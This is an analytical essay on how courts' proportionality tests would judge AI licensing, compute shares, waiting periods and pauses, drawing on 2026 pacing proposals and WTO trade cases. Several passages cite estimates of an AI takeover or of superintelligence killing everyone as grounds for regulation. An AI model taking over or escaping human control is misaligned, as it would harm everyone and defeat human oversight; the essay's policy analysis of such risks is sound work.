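# Proportionality Tests for AI Licensing, Capability Limits and Pauses

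## The proportionality test and the measures it would judge

Proportionality is the public law principle that a government restricting people's freedom must choose means that fit its purpose, and must not burden people more than the purpose warrants. Courts apply it by asking a series of questions about a challenged measure, and a measure that fails any one of them is unlawful. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) reports that almost every effective constitutional court in the world used this approach by the end of the 1990s, with the United States as a partial exception.

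The proportionality principle matters for artificial intelligence because some of the measures under discussion for frontier models would restrict developers heavily. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by training compute or by the developer's revenue. A government might require a licence to release such a model, cap models' capabilities, or pause development. A developer that challenged such a law would argue that a milder measure would have worked as well. Whether a court agreed would depend partly on how well the milder measures work, which nobody knows with much confidence, and partly on how the court set up the test.

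### The four stages

*Proportionality Review in Administrative Law* (Mathews, 2017) explains the stages with the example of a transport minister who bans most heavy trucks from highways during the day at weekends. A court first checks for a legitimate aim. Cutting congestion and improving safety are part of the minister's job, so the ban passes this stage, as nearly all measures do. The court then checks suitability, which requires the ban to contribute something to the aim, though it need not be the best possible measure. At the necessity stage, the court looks for another measure that would achieve the same purpose while restricting hauliers less. If none exists, the court moves to the balancing stage, where it weighs what the ban achieves against the burden on the people subject to it.

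EU, human rights and WTO judges usually leave out the legitimate-aim stage and count three stages. Most of the difficulty lies in the necessity stage, which historically came first.

In the late eighteenth century, German jurists reasoned that subjects had given up only as much freedom as the common welfare required. Günther Heinrich von Berg wrote that police law may restrict natural freedom only as far as a lawful goal requires. Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted the Prussian code of 1794, authorized the police to take the "necessary measures" for peace, security and order. This principle was advice to rulers until 1875, when Prussia's Higher Administrative Court opened and began to enforce it. In 1886 the court held that police could not make a landowner remove a post from the edge of his property, because a light on the post after dark would protect passers-by. The same year it ruled against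 police who had closed a whole shop because the owner distributed brandy without a licence.

Those judges mostly asked only whether a measure was necessary. A court in Jena took the same approach in 1929, in the case of a hunter who had shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser. It expressly refused to weigh the interests on each side and asked only whether the hunter had a gentler way of stopping the man. He had none, so the court held the shooting lawful. Rupprecht Krauss objected in a 1953 dissertation that this approach could allow a trivial public interest to justify a severe infringement, and he argued for balance as a further requirement. The German Federal Constitutional Court first separated necessity from balance in 1958, in a case about a Bavarian law on pharmacies.

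European judges adopted the test in trade cases during the 1970s, and it is now written into the EU's founding texts. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union limits the content and form of Union action to what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties. Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (2012), a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect the rights of others. The standard wording for bans on an economic activity comes from *Fedesa* (Court of Justice, 1990). The ban must be appropriate and necessary, the legislature must choose the least onerous measure when several are appropriate, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

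### The AI measures

Seven types of measure come up repeatedly in AI policy. They can be ranked roughly from least to most burdensome, although a slow licensing office could easily burden a developer more than a short pause would.

- Disclosure: a developer must report or publish facts about its models, tests or safeguards.
- Audit: an outsider checks a developer's tests, safeguards and conduct.
- Deployment restriction: a developer may build a model but may offer it only to certain users, for certain uses or with certain safeguards.
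- Licensing: nobody may develop or release a model without prior official approval.
- Capability limit: the law caps how capable a model may be, how fast capability may grow, or which models developers may use for AI research.
- Waiting period: a developer must wait a fixed time before releasing a new model or using it to build the next one.
- Pause: developers temporarily stop increasing the capability of frontier models.

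Audits, licences and capability limits all lean on evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

### Necessity in formal terms

Let M be the measure under challenge and A an alternative. E is how effective a measure is at achieving the aim, and B is the burden it imposes. M fails the necessity stage if there is an available alternative A such that

E(A) ≥ E(M) and B(A) < B(M).

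M can pass the necessity stage even if an alternative is much less restrictive but slightly less effective. In *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, Petersen (2020) describes how German tobacco producers challenged compulsory health warnings on their packets. The Constitutional Court upheld the warnings because no less restrictive means would have protected health equally well, and because health outweighed the producers' commercial interests. The necessity stage therefore removes wasteful burdens without settling how much safety a government should seek.

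The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) asks when a regulator may require a given evaluation. It plots evaluations by burden and effectiveness. An evaluation counts as necessary for its level of effectiveness if no less burdensome one is at least as effective. The paper compares three methods for testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval points the model to the relevant code and is cheap to run. BountyBench is closer to an expert's working conditions and takes more setting up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. All three methods contain evaluations that pass the necessity stage, each at its own level of effectiveness,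 so the choice among them is made at the balancing stage. The paper suggests starting with HonestCyberEval and moving to the more burdensome methods if signs of risk appear.

Mougan and colleagues do not discuss pauses, but their reasoning also applies to them. If a licence gives some protection that audits do not, and a pause gives some that a licence does not, then all three pass the necessity stage and the main dispute is about balance. That condition is far from certain, though. A pause in one country may push development to developers elsewhere, and this leakage lowers E(M), perhaps below what a licence would achieve. Effectiveness also depends on the risk in question. A pause stops new capabilities from appearing but does nothing about misuse of models already on the market, which a deployment restriction might greatly reduce.

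Balance has no comparably clear definition. The legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed a formula that multiplies three ratings for each side (the intensity of the interference, the abstract weight of the interest and the reliability of the factual assumptions) and divides one product by the other. Alexy rates a light interference 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. Petersen objects that these ratings only show rank, so 1, 10 and 15 would be just as defensible. The choice of numbers can change the result. If intensity and weight share a scale and reliability is equal, a side with two moderate ratings ties 4 to 4 with a side that has one serious and one light rating on Alexy's numbers, but wins 100 to 15 on the other set. Petersen does not conclude that balancing is irrational, since people regularly choose between incommensurable things. The harder question is why a judge's choice should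 override a legislature's, and Petersen finds that the German court relies on much narrower grounds than Alexy's model when it strikes down a statute.

### The description of the aim

E measures progress towards an aim, so whoever describes the aim has a lot of influence over the result. In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year is 10 in 1,000 without any new law, 4 in 1,000 with audits, and 1 in 1,000 with a pause.

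Suppose the law's aim is to "reduce catastrophic risk", and the government has decided that a risk of 5 in 1,000 is tolerable. Audits reach that level with a smaller burden, so the pause fails. If the government will tolerate only 2 in 1,000, audits fall short and the pause survives. If it names no level, a court has to compare how much each measure reduces risk, and the pause survives because it reduces risk more than audits do.

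Now suppose the aim is to "prevent any model above capability X". Audits do not stop anyone from building such a model, so they do nothing to achieve that aim. A pause set at X passes almost by definition, even if audits would reduce the chance of catastrophe to the same 1 in 1,000.

In 1961 the German scholar Peter Lerche noted a version of this problem: a government can present any measure as necessary if it defines the purpose widely enough. With AI, a government can do the same with a narrow purpose by writing the measure into it. Lerche concluded that courts also need the balance stage. That helps here, because a court that weighs the value of keeping models below X has to ask what the cap is for, which is presumably to reduce catastrophic risk. Stating a level of protection, meaning the amount of remaining risk that the government accepts, is a more honest way to set up the comparison.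 It also means that the government makes the most important decision before the necessity stage begins.

### Proof and deference

In a real case nobody would have figures like these. When there is too little evidence about an alternative, the party with the burden of proof loses. If nobody knows whether audits would work as well as a pause, the pause fails when the government must show that they would not, and survives when the developer must show that they would. Canada's Supreme Court put the burden on the law's defenders in *Oakes*, its leading case of 1986. Other courts make challengers show that a less restrictive alternative exists, which Mathews lists as one way judges soften the test.

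Another way is deference, where a court accepts a factual or predictive judgment it might not have made itself. Under strict review, judges decide for themselves whether a less restrictive alternative would work, while under deferential review they ask only whether the government's view was clearly wrong. In EU law the standard depends largely on who made the rule. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017), judges usually strike down the EU's own acts only if they are manifestly disproportionate, but hold acts of member states to a least-restrictive-means test. In *Fedesa*, for example, the Court stated the strict test and then added that a measure of agricultural policy is unlawful only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The usual justification for deference, which Mougan and colleagues repeat for AI evaluations, is that a court is no better placed than the regulator to redo a complex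 technical assessment in hindsight.

Courts could therefore rule differently on a pause in an EU regulation and an identical pause in one member state's law, even on the same evidence.

American and WTO judges also compare a measure with milder alternatives, but in different settings. American strict scrutiny, which Stone Sweet and Mathews consider the closest relative of the European test, applies only to some rights.

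| Form | Where it applies | Question about milder measures | Final weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU acts, and national measures that restrict EU freedoms | Would a less onerous measure serve the aim equally well? | A separate balance stage |
| American | Strict scrutiny for some rights; many other laws need only a rational basis | Is this the least restrictive means to a compelling interest? | No separate stage |
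| WTO | National measures that restrict trade | Would a reasonably available measure that restricts trade less reach the country's own level of protection? | Within the necessity question |

### Precaution

The precautionary principle is the legal idea that lets governments act before the science is settled. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle entered the EU treaties the same year, but its definition and scope in EU law are still uncertain, as Ferri (2025) notes in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*.

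The main official guidance is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Commission wrote it with the environment and human, animal and plant health in mind, and it does not change the treaties or legislation. A government may invoke the principle once it has identified a potentially harmful effect and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision. Any measure the government chooses must follow the same rules as other risk measures. It must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures, and the government must examine costs and benefits and review the measure as the science develops.

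A precautionary measure must therefore still pass the necessity stage. The European Commission rules out aiming at zero risk and tells governments to consider lighter options that protect equally well, such as tighter controls, less exposure or provisional limits. It accepts that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others, but gives no rule for telling them apart. It also notes that an incomplete risk assessment can sharply reduce the number of options. This seems right, and it matters for AI because a regulator that cannot say which uses of a model are dangerous cannot write a deployment restriction aimed at those uses.

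A precautionary measure may stay in force as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk remains too high to impose on society. Meanwhile, research has to continue. For food and plant health measures under WTO rules, the Commission adds that tight budgets and political priorities do not excuse long delays. A government that paused AI development on these terms would owe developers a serious effort to find out whether the pause was still needed.

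The Communication also discusses who must prove that a product is safe. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, European law treats a product as hazardous until its maker has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission declined to make this a general rule and left it to case-by-case decisions. A licensing law for frontier models would likewise require developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. A court could still require the government to prove that the law itself is necessary, which is a separate issue from whether a model is safe.

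## The 2026 proposals to slow or pause frontier AI, and what each restricts

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. No government imposed one, and training continued.

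The proposals of 2026 are more varied and mostly more technical. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The request restricts nobody, but it popularized the word "pacing", which now covers several different kinds of rules. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing, which means choosing the speed of progress, from a pause. Pacing rules can limit inputs such as compute, require a company to meet safety standards before going further, or cap how much progress it may make at a time. These rules burden different people, which matters a lot at the necessity stage.

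### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. The paper sets out four options for federal law, all of which would bind American frontier companies. The group would start with a pause, because it needs the least preparation, and then move to rules that are better but harder to run.

The pause would forbid companies to improve the capabilities of frontier models, including models they use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers and to leave the rest idle. The pause has no set length and would last until rules that allow training to resume were ready. Companies might still stockpile generated data for later training, and human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

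The compute-share option would allow some development to continue. A company would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code, because an auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and a company that did capabilities research in public would pay the whole cost but share the gains with its competitors. The company would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The safety share would start at around 5%, and the government would adjust both shares as it measured how fast capabilities were growing.

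The nine-month rule restricts which models a company may use for AI research. A developer could train and sell a new model immediately but could not use it to help build the next one until about nine months after training finished. The public would therefore often get a model before the developer's own researchers could use it. The more AI speeds up AI research, the more the rule slows developers. A court might like this because the burden grows with the danger, at least for people who think the danger comes mainly from AI building AI. The group recommends adopting either this rule or the compute shares, but not both.

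Under the risk ceiling, a company could develop whatever it liked as long as outside assessors estimated that the existential risk from its operations was below a limit, such as 1% a month. The assessors would have the same access as employees, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The AI Futures Project calls the 1% limit enormously high in one sense, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It chose the number by asking what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China. In its example, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the ceiling lowers this to about 40%.

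Of the four options, only the risk ceiling writes a level of protection into law, though a monthly limit does so only partly. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. Over 36 months it would be about 66%. A government would therefore have to know how long the dangerous period would last to know how much risk it had accepted.

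The group's views have since hardened. In November, Westover argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would fall back on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would give dangerous companies a stamp of approval. This is a serious problem for the risk ceiling, which depends entirely on such judgments.

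Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, with independent auditors checking what companies report. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent a takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) found such caps about as good as deployment lags like the nine-month rule, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more of its effect later.

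### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's own

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a slowdown but opposes a general pause. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the rate of progress, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He considers current models far more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be worth having.

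In November, a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule linking capability to safety. Under the speed limit, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models until a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed. An agency could extend this period substantially. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The government could also block a release, or internal training and use, if a model posed an unacceptable risk.

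Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons, which belong to different stages of the proportionality test. The first is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which concerns leakage and so whether a pause would be effective. The second is that the technology has great benefits, and losing them is part of the burden of a pause. The third is that Amodei believes companies can build it safely, which amounts to a claim that milder measures would be enough. This third reason is the most disputed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risk to a very small level would probably take many years of slowdown, which no country could manage alone. The group now wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate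 with China.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work may continue. Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the postponement, and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

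No government imposed these steps, so nobody can challenge them as disproportionate. They still provide some evidence about burden, because a company in a close race has tried a two-week wait, which it calls an experiment, and judged it bearable, at least for now.

Lifland estimates how much time each step would buy:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
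|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same modelling, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These numbers are medians of wide distributions, from a group that wants stronger measures, and the estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that it applies to every incremental improvement. But it seems right that the number of weeks in a rule is a poor guide to its burden or its effectiveness. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. Such a delay may well matter that much to Anthropic's commercial position while hardly affecting when dangerous capabilities arrive.

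### Bills in Congress and an international halt

Three members of the US House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency for frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. The government would also get emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power is much narrower than a pause because officials would first have to identify a dangerous model. States could adopt stronger rules.

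A discussion draft followed in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft and two rival bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of the rival bills would also require a licence for every release of an advanced model. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill that would go further and ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

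The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress worldwide until superintelligence could be developed safely, potentially for decades. The agreement would:

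- ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in training
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs alone
- forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility (16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025)
- restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement hard to verify.

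People could keep using existing models, but the ban on new training is strict. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so even a company far behind the frontier would be barred from training another model on that scale.

Scher and colleagues want a global agreement because they expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese developers also learn from American models and would lose that help. On either estimate, a purely American pause would be useful for a fairly short time because development would continue elsewhere. A global agreement would avoid much of this leakage but burden far more people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial capabilities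 and the American lead, cost industry and investors money, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

### Who bears the burdens

The necessity stage requires comparing burdens, and the proposals differ in whom they restrict and how much. The table lists the main burdens. It leaves out any remaining risk of catastrophe because that already counts under effectiveness, and counting it again as a burden on the public would penalize weak measures twice.

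| Measure | Frontier developers | New entrants | Customers | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release licence | Delayed sales, application costs | Similar costs with less revenue to cover them | Later access to new models | Later access to new models | Later benefits from new models |
| Waiting period or nine-month rule | Slower research, audits of internal use | None while they stay behind the frontier | Little at first, then slower improvement | Company staff work with older models | Slower arrival of benefits |
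| Compute shares | Little compute for capabilities research, a quarter spent on published safety work | Little while they stay behind the frontier | More capacity on existing models, slower improvement | Less capabilities work, more published safety work | Slower arrival of benefits |
| Risk ceiling | Assessment costs, a possible halt, exposure to biased assessors | Assessment costs once they near the frontier | Uncertain access to new models | Uncertain limits on company research | Uncertain delay to benefits |
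| US pause | No capability gains | Blocked once they reach the frontier | More capacity, no new frontier models | No work on frontier capabilities | Benefits delayed while it lasts |
| International halt | No large training runs, inspections | No large training runs, no large private clusters | Existing models and small new ones | Legal limits on some topics | Benefits delayed perhaps for decades, some risk of abuse |

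Some effects of a pause are advantages. If it forces companies to use all their compute to serve customers, customers should get more capacity and perhaps lower prices, though no new models.

Measures can be hard to rank by severity even for a single group. A company under the pause could sell all its compute, while one under the compute shares would have to use a quarter of it for research that it gave away. A company short of cash might therefore prefer the pause, even though the pause seems clearly harsher on frontier developers than the compute shares. One that expected to win the research race would certainly not prefer it.

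A waiting period would also bring some of the burden of an audit regime, which is easy to overlook. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a rule on internal use with no compute provisions needs audited reports of how companies use their chips, because a company could break the rule on unmonitored chips.

Other comparisons are easy because one measure leaves everybody at least as free as the other does. If the rules are otherwise the same, a 14-day wait is milder than a 90-day wait, which is milder than a nine-month one. Likewise, a six-month pause is milder than a twelve-month one, and a rule that exempts safety research is milder than one that does not. The more important comparisons are harder because they are between different kinds of measure.

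### A release licence against a waiting period

To compare burdens alone, suppose that a release licence and a waiting period for internal research would reduce catastrophic risk equally. This is unlikely in practice, since a licence mostly addresses what customers do with a model and a waiting period addresses what the developer does with it. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 (no burden) upwards. They reflect the assumption that frontier developers care more about the speed of their research than about a few weeks of sales. For simplicity, the ratings omit researchers and the public.

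| Group | Release licence | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 2 | 4 |
| New entrants | 3 | 0 |
| Customers | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

A court could compare M and A in at least three ways. Let b_i(X) be the burden that measure X places on group i.

The most cautious rule treats A as milder only if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off:

b_i(A) ≤ b_i(M) for every group i, with b_i(A) < b_i(M) for at least one.

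Under this rule, one measure is milder than another if switching to it would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Neither the licence nor the waiting period is milder than the other, because the licence is worse for entrants and customers and the waiting period is worse for frontier developers. Better numbers would not settle which is milder as long as each measure is worse for somebody.

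A narrower rule counts only the burden on the group c whose rights are at issue in the case:

b_c(A) < b_c(M).

The American and WTO tests work roughly like this, since each looks at a single kind of burden. That usually gives an answer, but here it depends on who sues. If the government adopts the waiting period, a frontier developer can argue that the licence would burden it less (2 against 4). If the government adopts the licence, a start-up can say the same of the waiting period (0 against 3). Each law would fail because of the other, so the government could adopt neither, even though it needed one of them. This is a strong objection to considering only the claimant's burden.

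The remaining rule adds up the burdens, with a weight w_i for each group:

Σ w_i b_i(A) < Σ w_i b_i(M).

With equal weights, the waiting period is milder, with a total burden of 5 against 8 for the licence. If the burden on frontier developers is given triple weight, the licence is milder, at 12 against 13. A court might give these developers extra weight because the law targets them directly, or less weight because they create the risk. With any weighting, the court would already be deciding whose interests matter more, which is a question for the later balancing stage. Petersen's objection to Alexy's numbers also applies to these ratings.

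In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch proposes a "Pareto principle" for AI regulation, which differs from the first rule despite the similar name. Under it, regulators should prefer narrow procedural safeguards, such as good documentation and clear accountability, that achieve a lot of safety while hindering innovation little. The principle is useful for finding alternatives that a court should consider, but it gives no method for comparing a burden on start-ups with a burden on frontier developers. The article is also about liability and discrimination law, so it provides no evidence that documentation would reduce catastrophic risk as much as a pause. The "moratorium" that Herbosch criticizes is a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, not a pause in AI development. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 that July.

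### The third-party condition

German constitutional law has an answer to the problem of the two failing laws. In the Federal Constitutional Court's usual formula, a measure is unnecessary only if an equally effective alternative would burden the rights-holder less and would not burden third parties or the public more. In symbols, A is milder than M if

b_c(A) < b_c(M), and b_i(A) ≤ b_i(M) for every other group i.

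This is the Pareto rule with the added requirement that the claimant be among those who gain. A frontier developer challenging the waiting period could no longer cite the licence as a less restrictive alternative, because the licence is worse for entrants and customers. Nor could a start-up challenging the licence cite the waiting period, which is worse for frontier developers. Both measures would pass the necessity stage, and the court would compare them only at the balancing stage, if at all.

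The condition is sensible because, without it, courts would push governments towards measures that shift burdens from the people in court to people who are not there. But it makes necessity much easier to satisfy. Read literally, it would let a very harsh measure pass if the alternative placed even one small burden on someone else. For instance, auditors with direct access to a company's computers might see some of its users' data, so the government could argue that audits are not milder than a pause. A court could refuse to count such small burdens, but it would then have to decide which burdens are small enough to ignore, which again means weighing one group's interests against another's.

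In that case the argument would probably fail anyway. A pause also needs auditors, and it deprives customers of new models, so audits are likely to be better for nearly everyone if they work. The dispute between audits and a pause is then mainly about whether the evidence shows that audits would work as well as a pause. The comparison between a pause and a release licence is less clear. If the pause covered only frontier models and the licence covered every advanced model, smaller companies that never reach the frontier would be better off under the pause. Frontier developers could then not use the licence to show that the pause was unnecessary, even if they strongly preferred the licence.

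A developer challenging a pause would therefore do better to propose a lighter version of the same pause, such as a shorter one or one that exempts safety research. Neither would restrict anyone more than the original, so the third-party condition would be met and only effectiveness would be in dispute. The government could reply that exemptions would make the pause less effective if companies relabelled their capabilities research as safety work. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring from its nine-month rule, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

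## Bans on asbestos and retreaded tyres: when a lighter measure is a real alternative

Judges in trade disputes have had to decide whether a government may ban a dangerous product when its opponent argues that careful handling would protect people just as well. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit import bans and laws that favour domestic goods. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows some exceptions, including measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". In each case below, a panel ruled first and the WTO's Appellate Body then heard appeals on points of law.

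### What "reasonably available" means

In 1990 Korea made small beef retailers choose between selling domestic and imported beef. Most chose domestic, and by 1998 about 5,000 shops sold imported beef, while about 45,000 sold domestic beef. Korea said that separate shops stopped butchers from passing off cheaper foreign beef as Korean.

In *Korea – Beef* (WTO, 2000), the Appellate Body said that a necessary measure need not be indispensable, but must be much closer to indispensable than to merely making a contribution. Judges weigh how important the protected interest is, how much the measure helps protect it, and how much the measure restricts trade. They also ask whether the government could reasonably have used an alternative that broke the trade rules less or not at all.

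Korea lost because it could have used ordinary policing instead of separate shops. It already did so against similar frauds, such as selling dairy beef as beef from the native Hanwoo breed, and in restaurants, which sold about 45% of imported beef. Korea replied that it wanted to eliminate fraud in shops and could not afford to police thousands of them around the clock. The Appellate Body assumed that Korea really wanted to reduce fraud considerably, because eliminating it would probably require a total ban on imports. It also found that Korea could target its checks and spend more on them. Separate shops had moved most of the cost of enforcement from the state to imported beef and its sellers.

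A government may choose its level of protection, but judges may infer the level it actually sought from how the measure works. If a pause left existing AI models on the market, the government could hardly claim that its aim was to eliminate all risk from AI.

In *US – Gambling* (WTO, 2005), the Appellate Body set out who has to prove what. Antigua had challenced three US federal laws against remote gambling under the WTO's agreement on services, which has a similar exception for public morals and public order. The panel ruled against the United States because the US had refused to consult Antigua about other solutions. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because nobody knows in advance what consultations will produce, so judges cannot compare them with a law. Antigua had named no other alternative that dealt with the special risks of remote gambling, so the laws passed the necessity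 test.

An alternative is not reasonably available if it exists only in theory, or if it would put an undue burden on the government, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. It must also let the government reach its chosen level of protection. A dispute then runs as follows:

1. The complaining country shows that the measure breaches a trade rule.
2. The defending country makes an initial case that the measure is necessary, with evidence about the interest at stake, the measure's contribution and its effect on trade. It need not go through every conceivable alternative.
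3. The complaining country names an alternative that restricts trade less.
4. The defending country shows that the alternative would fall short of its level of protection or is not reasonably available. If it shows either, the measure is necessary.
5. The defending country must also apply the measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries, and without using it as a disguised restriction on trade.

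A complainant with a concrete proposal can meet step 3 fairly easily. If courts used this procedure for AI, a developer could propose a particular audit regime, and the government would have to explain why that regime was not good enough. The outcome would then depend heavily on how much the government has to show at step 4.

### Controlled use of asbestos

France banned asbestos from 1 January 1997. The decree temporarily exempted some existing products containing chrysotile, or white asbestos, where no safer substitute could do the same job, and required a yearly review of the exemptions. Canada, which mined and exported chrysotile, argued that France should have relied on "controlled use", which would have let people keep using chrysotile cement and other dense products if they followed safe-handling rules. The European Communities defended the ban.

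In *European Communities – Asbestos* (WTO, 2001), Canada failed at step 1. The Appellate Body found that Canada had not proved that asbestos products and their substitutes were "like" products, and so had not shown that France treated imports unfairly. The Appellate Body still ruled on whether the ban was necessary.

The Appellate Body relied on the panel's findings of fact. The panel had found that the effectiveness of controlled use in general remained unproven. Even where people could apply the practices more reliably, exposure could sometimes stay high enough to leave a significant risk of disease. Controlled use was especially doubtful for building workers and DIY enthusiasts, the most important users of chrysotile cement. Scientists had also found no safe level of exposure for lung cancer or mesothelioma, another cancer, so even a little remaining exposure mattered.

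France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related health risks. The Appellate Body reasoned that nobody could reasonably expect France to adopt an alternative that let those risks continue. Canada had argued that a government may reject an alternative only if it is impossible to implement, but the Appellate Body disagreed. Canada also objected that the substitute fibres might be dangerous. The Appellate Body replied that the evidence showed they were less dangerous than chrysotile, and that a country may replace a very risky product with a less risky one.

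Canada's natural resources minister, Ralph Goodale, still said after the ruling that controlled use of asbestos protected health as well as a ban, as edie reported in *WTO upholds French asbestos ban*. If Goodale was right, controlled use was a real alternative and France's ban was unnecessary. France won because the evidence for his view was weak, so doubt about the alternative favoured the ban.

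France's choice of a very high level of protection was also a major reason the ban was upheld. Regan (2007) argues in *The meaning of 'necessary' in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV* that the Appellate Body has often stated a balancing test but has never applied one, because it also lets every country choose its own level of protection. The asbestos ruling fits this description. The Appellate Body said that saving lives was of the highest importance, but it never asked whether the lives saved justified the losses to Canadian exporters. A government defending a pause under WTO-style rules would therefore have less to fear from the argument that the pause's burdens outweigh its benefits than in a European court that weighs the two as a separate step.

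### Brazil's tyres

Brazil banned imports of used tyres and of retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new tread. Retreaded tyres become waste sooner than new tyres do, and some standards allow a car tyre to be retreaded only once. Mosquitoes that carry dengue, yellow fever and malaria breed in discarded tyres, and tyre fires give off toxic smoke. The European Communities challenged the ban on retreaded tyres and argued that Brazil should manage its waste better instead.

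Both sides had thus swapped positions since the asbestos dispute. Brazil had supported Canada in that case and argued, according to the WTO panel's report (2000), that modern, controlled uses of chrysotile already protected people.

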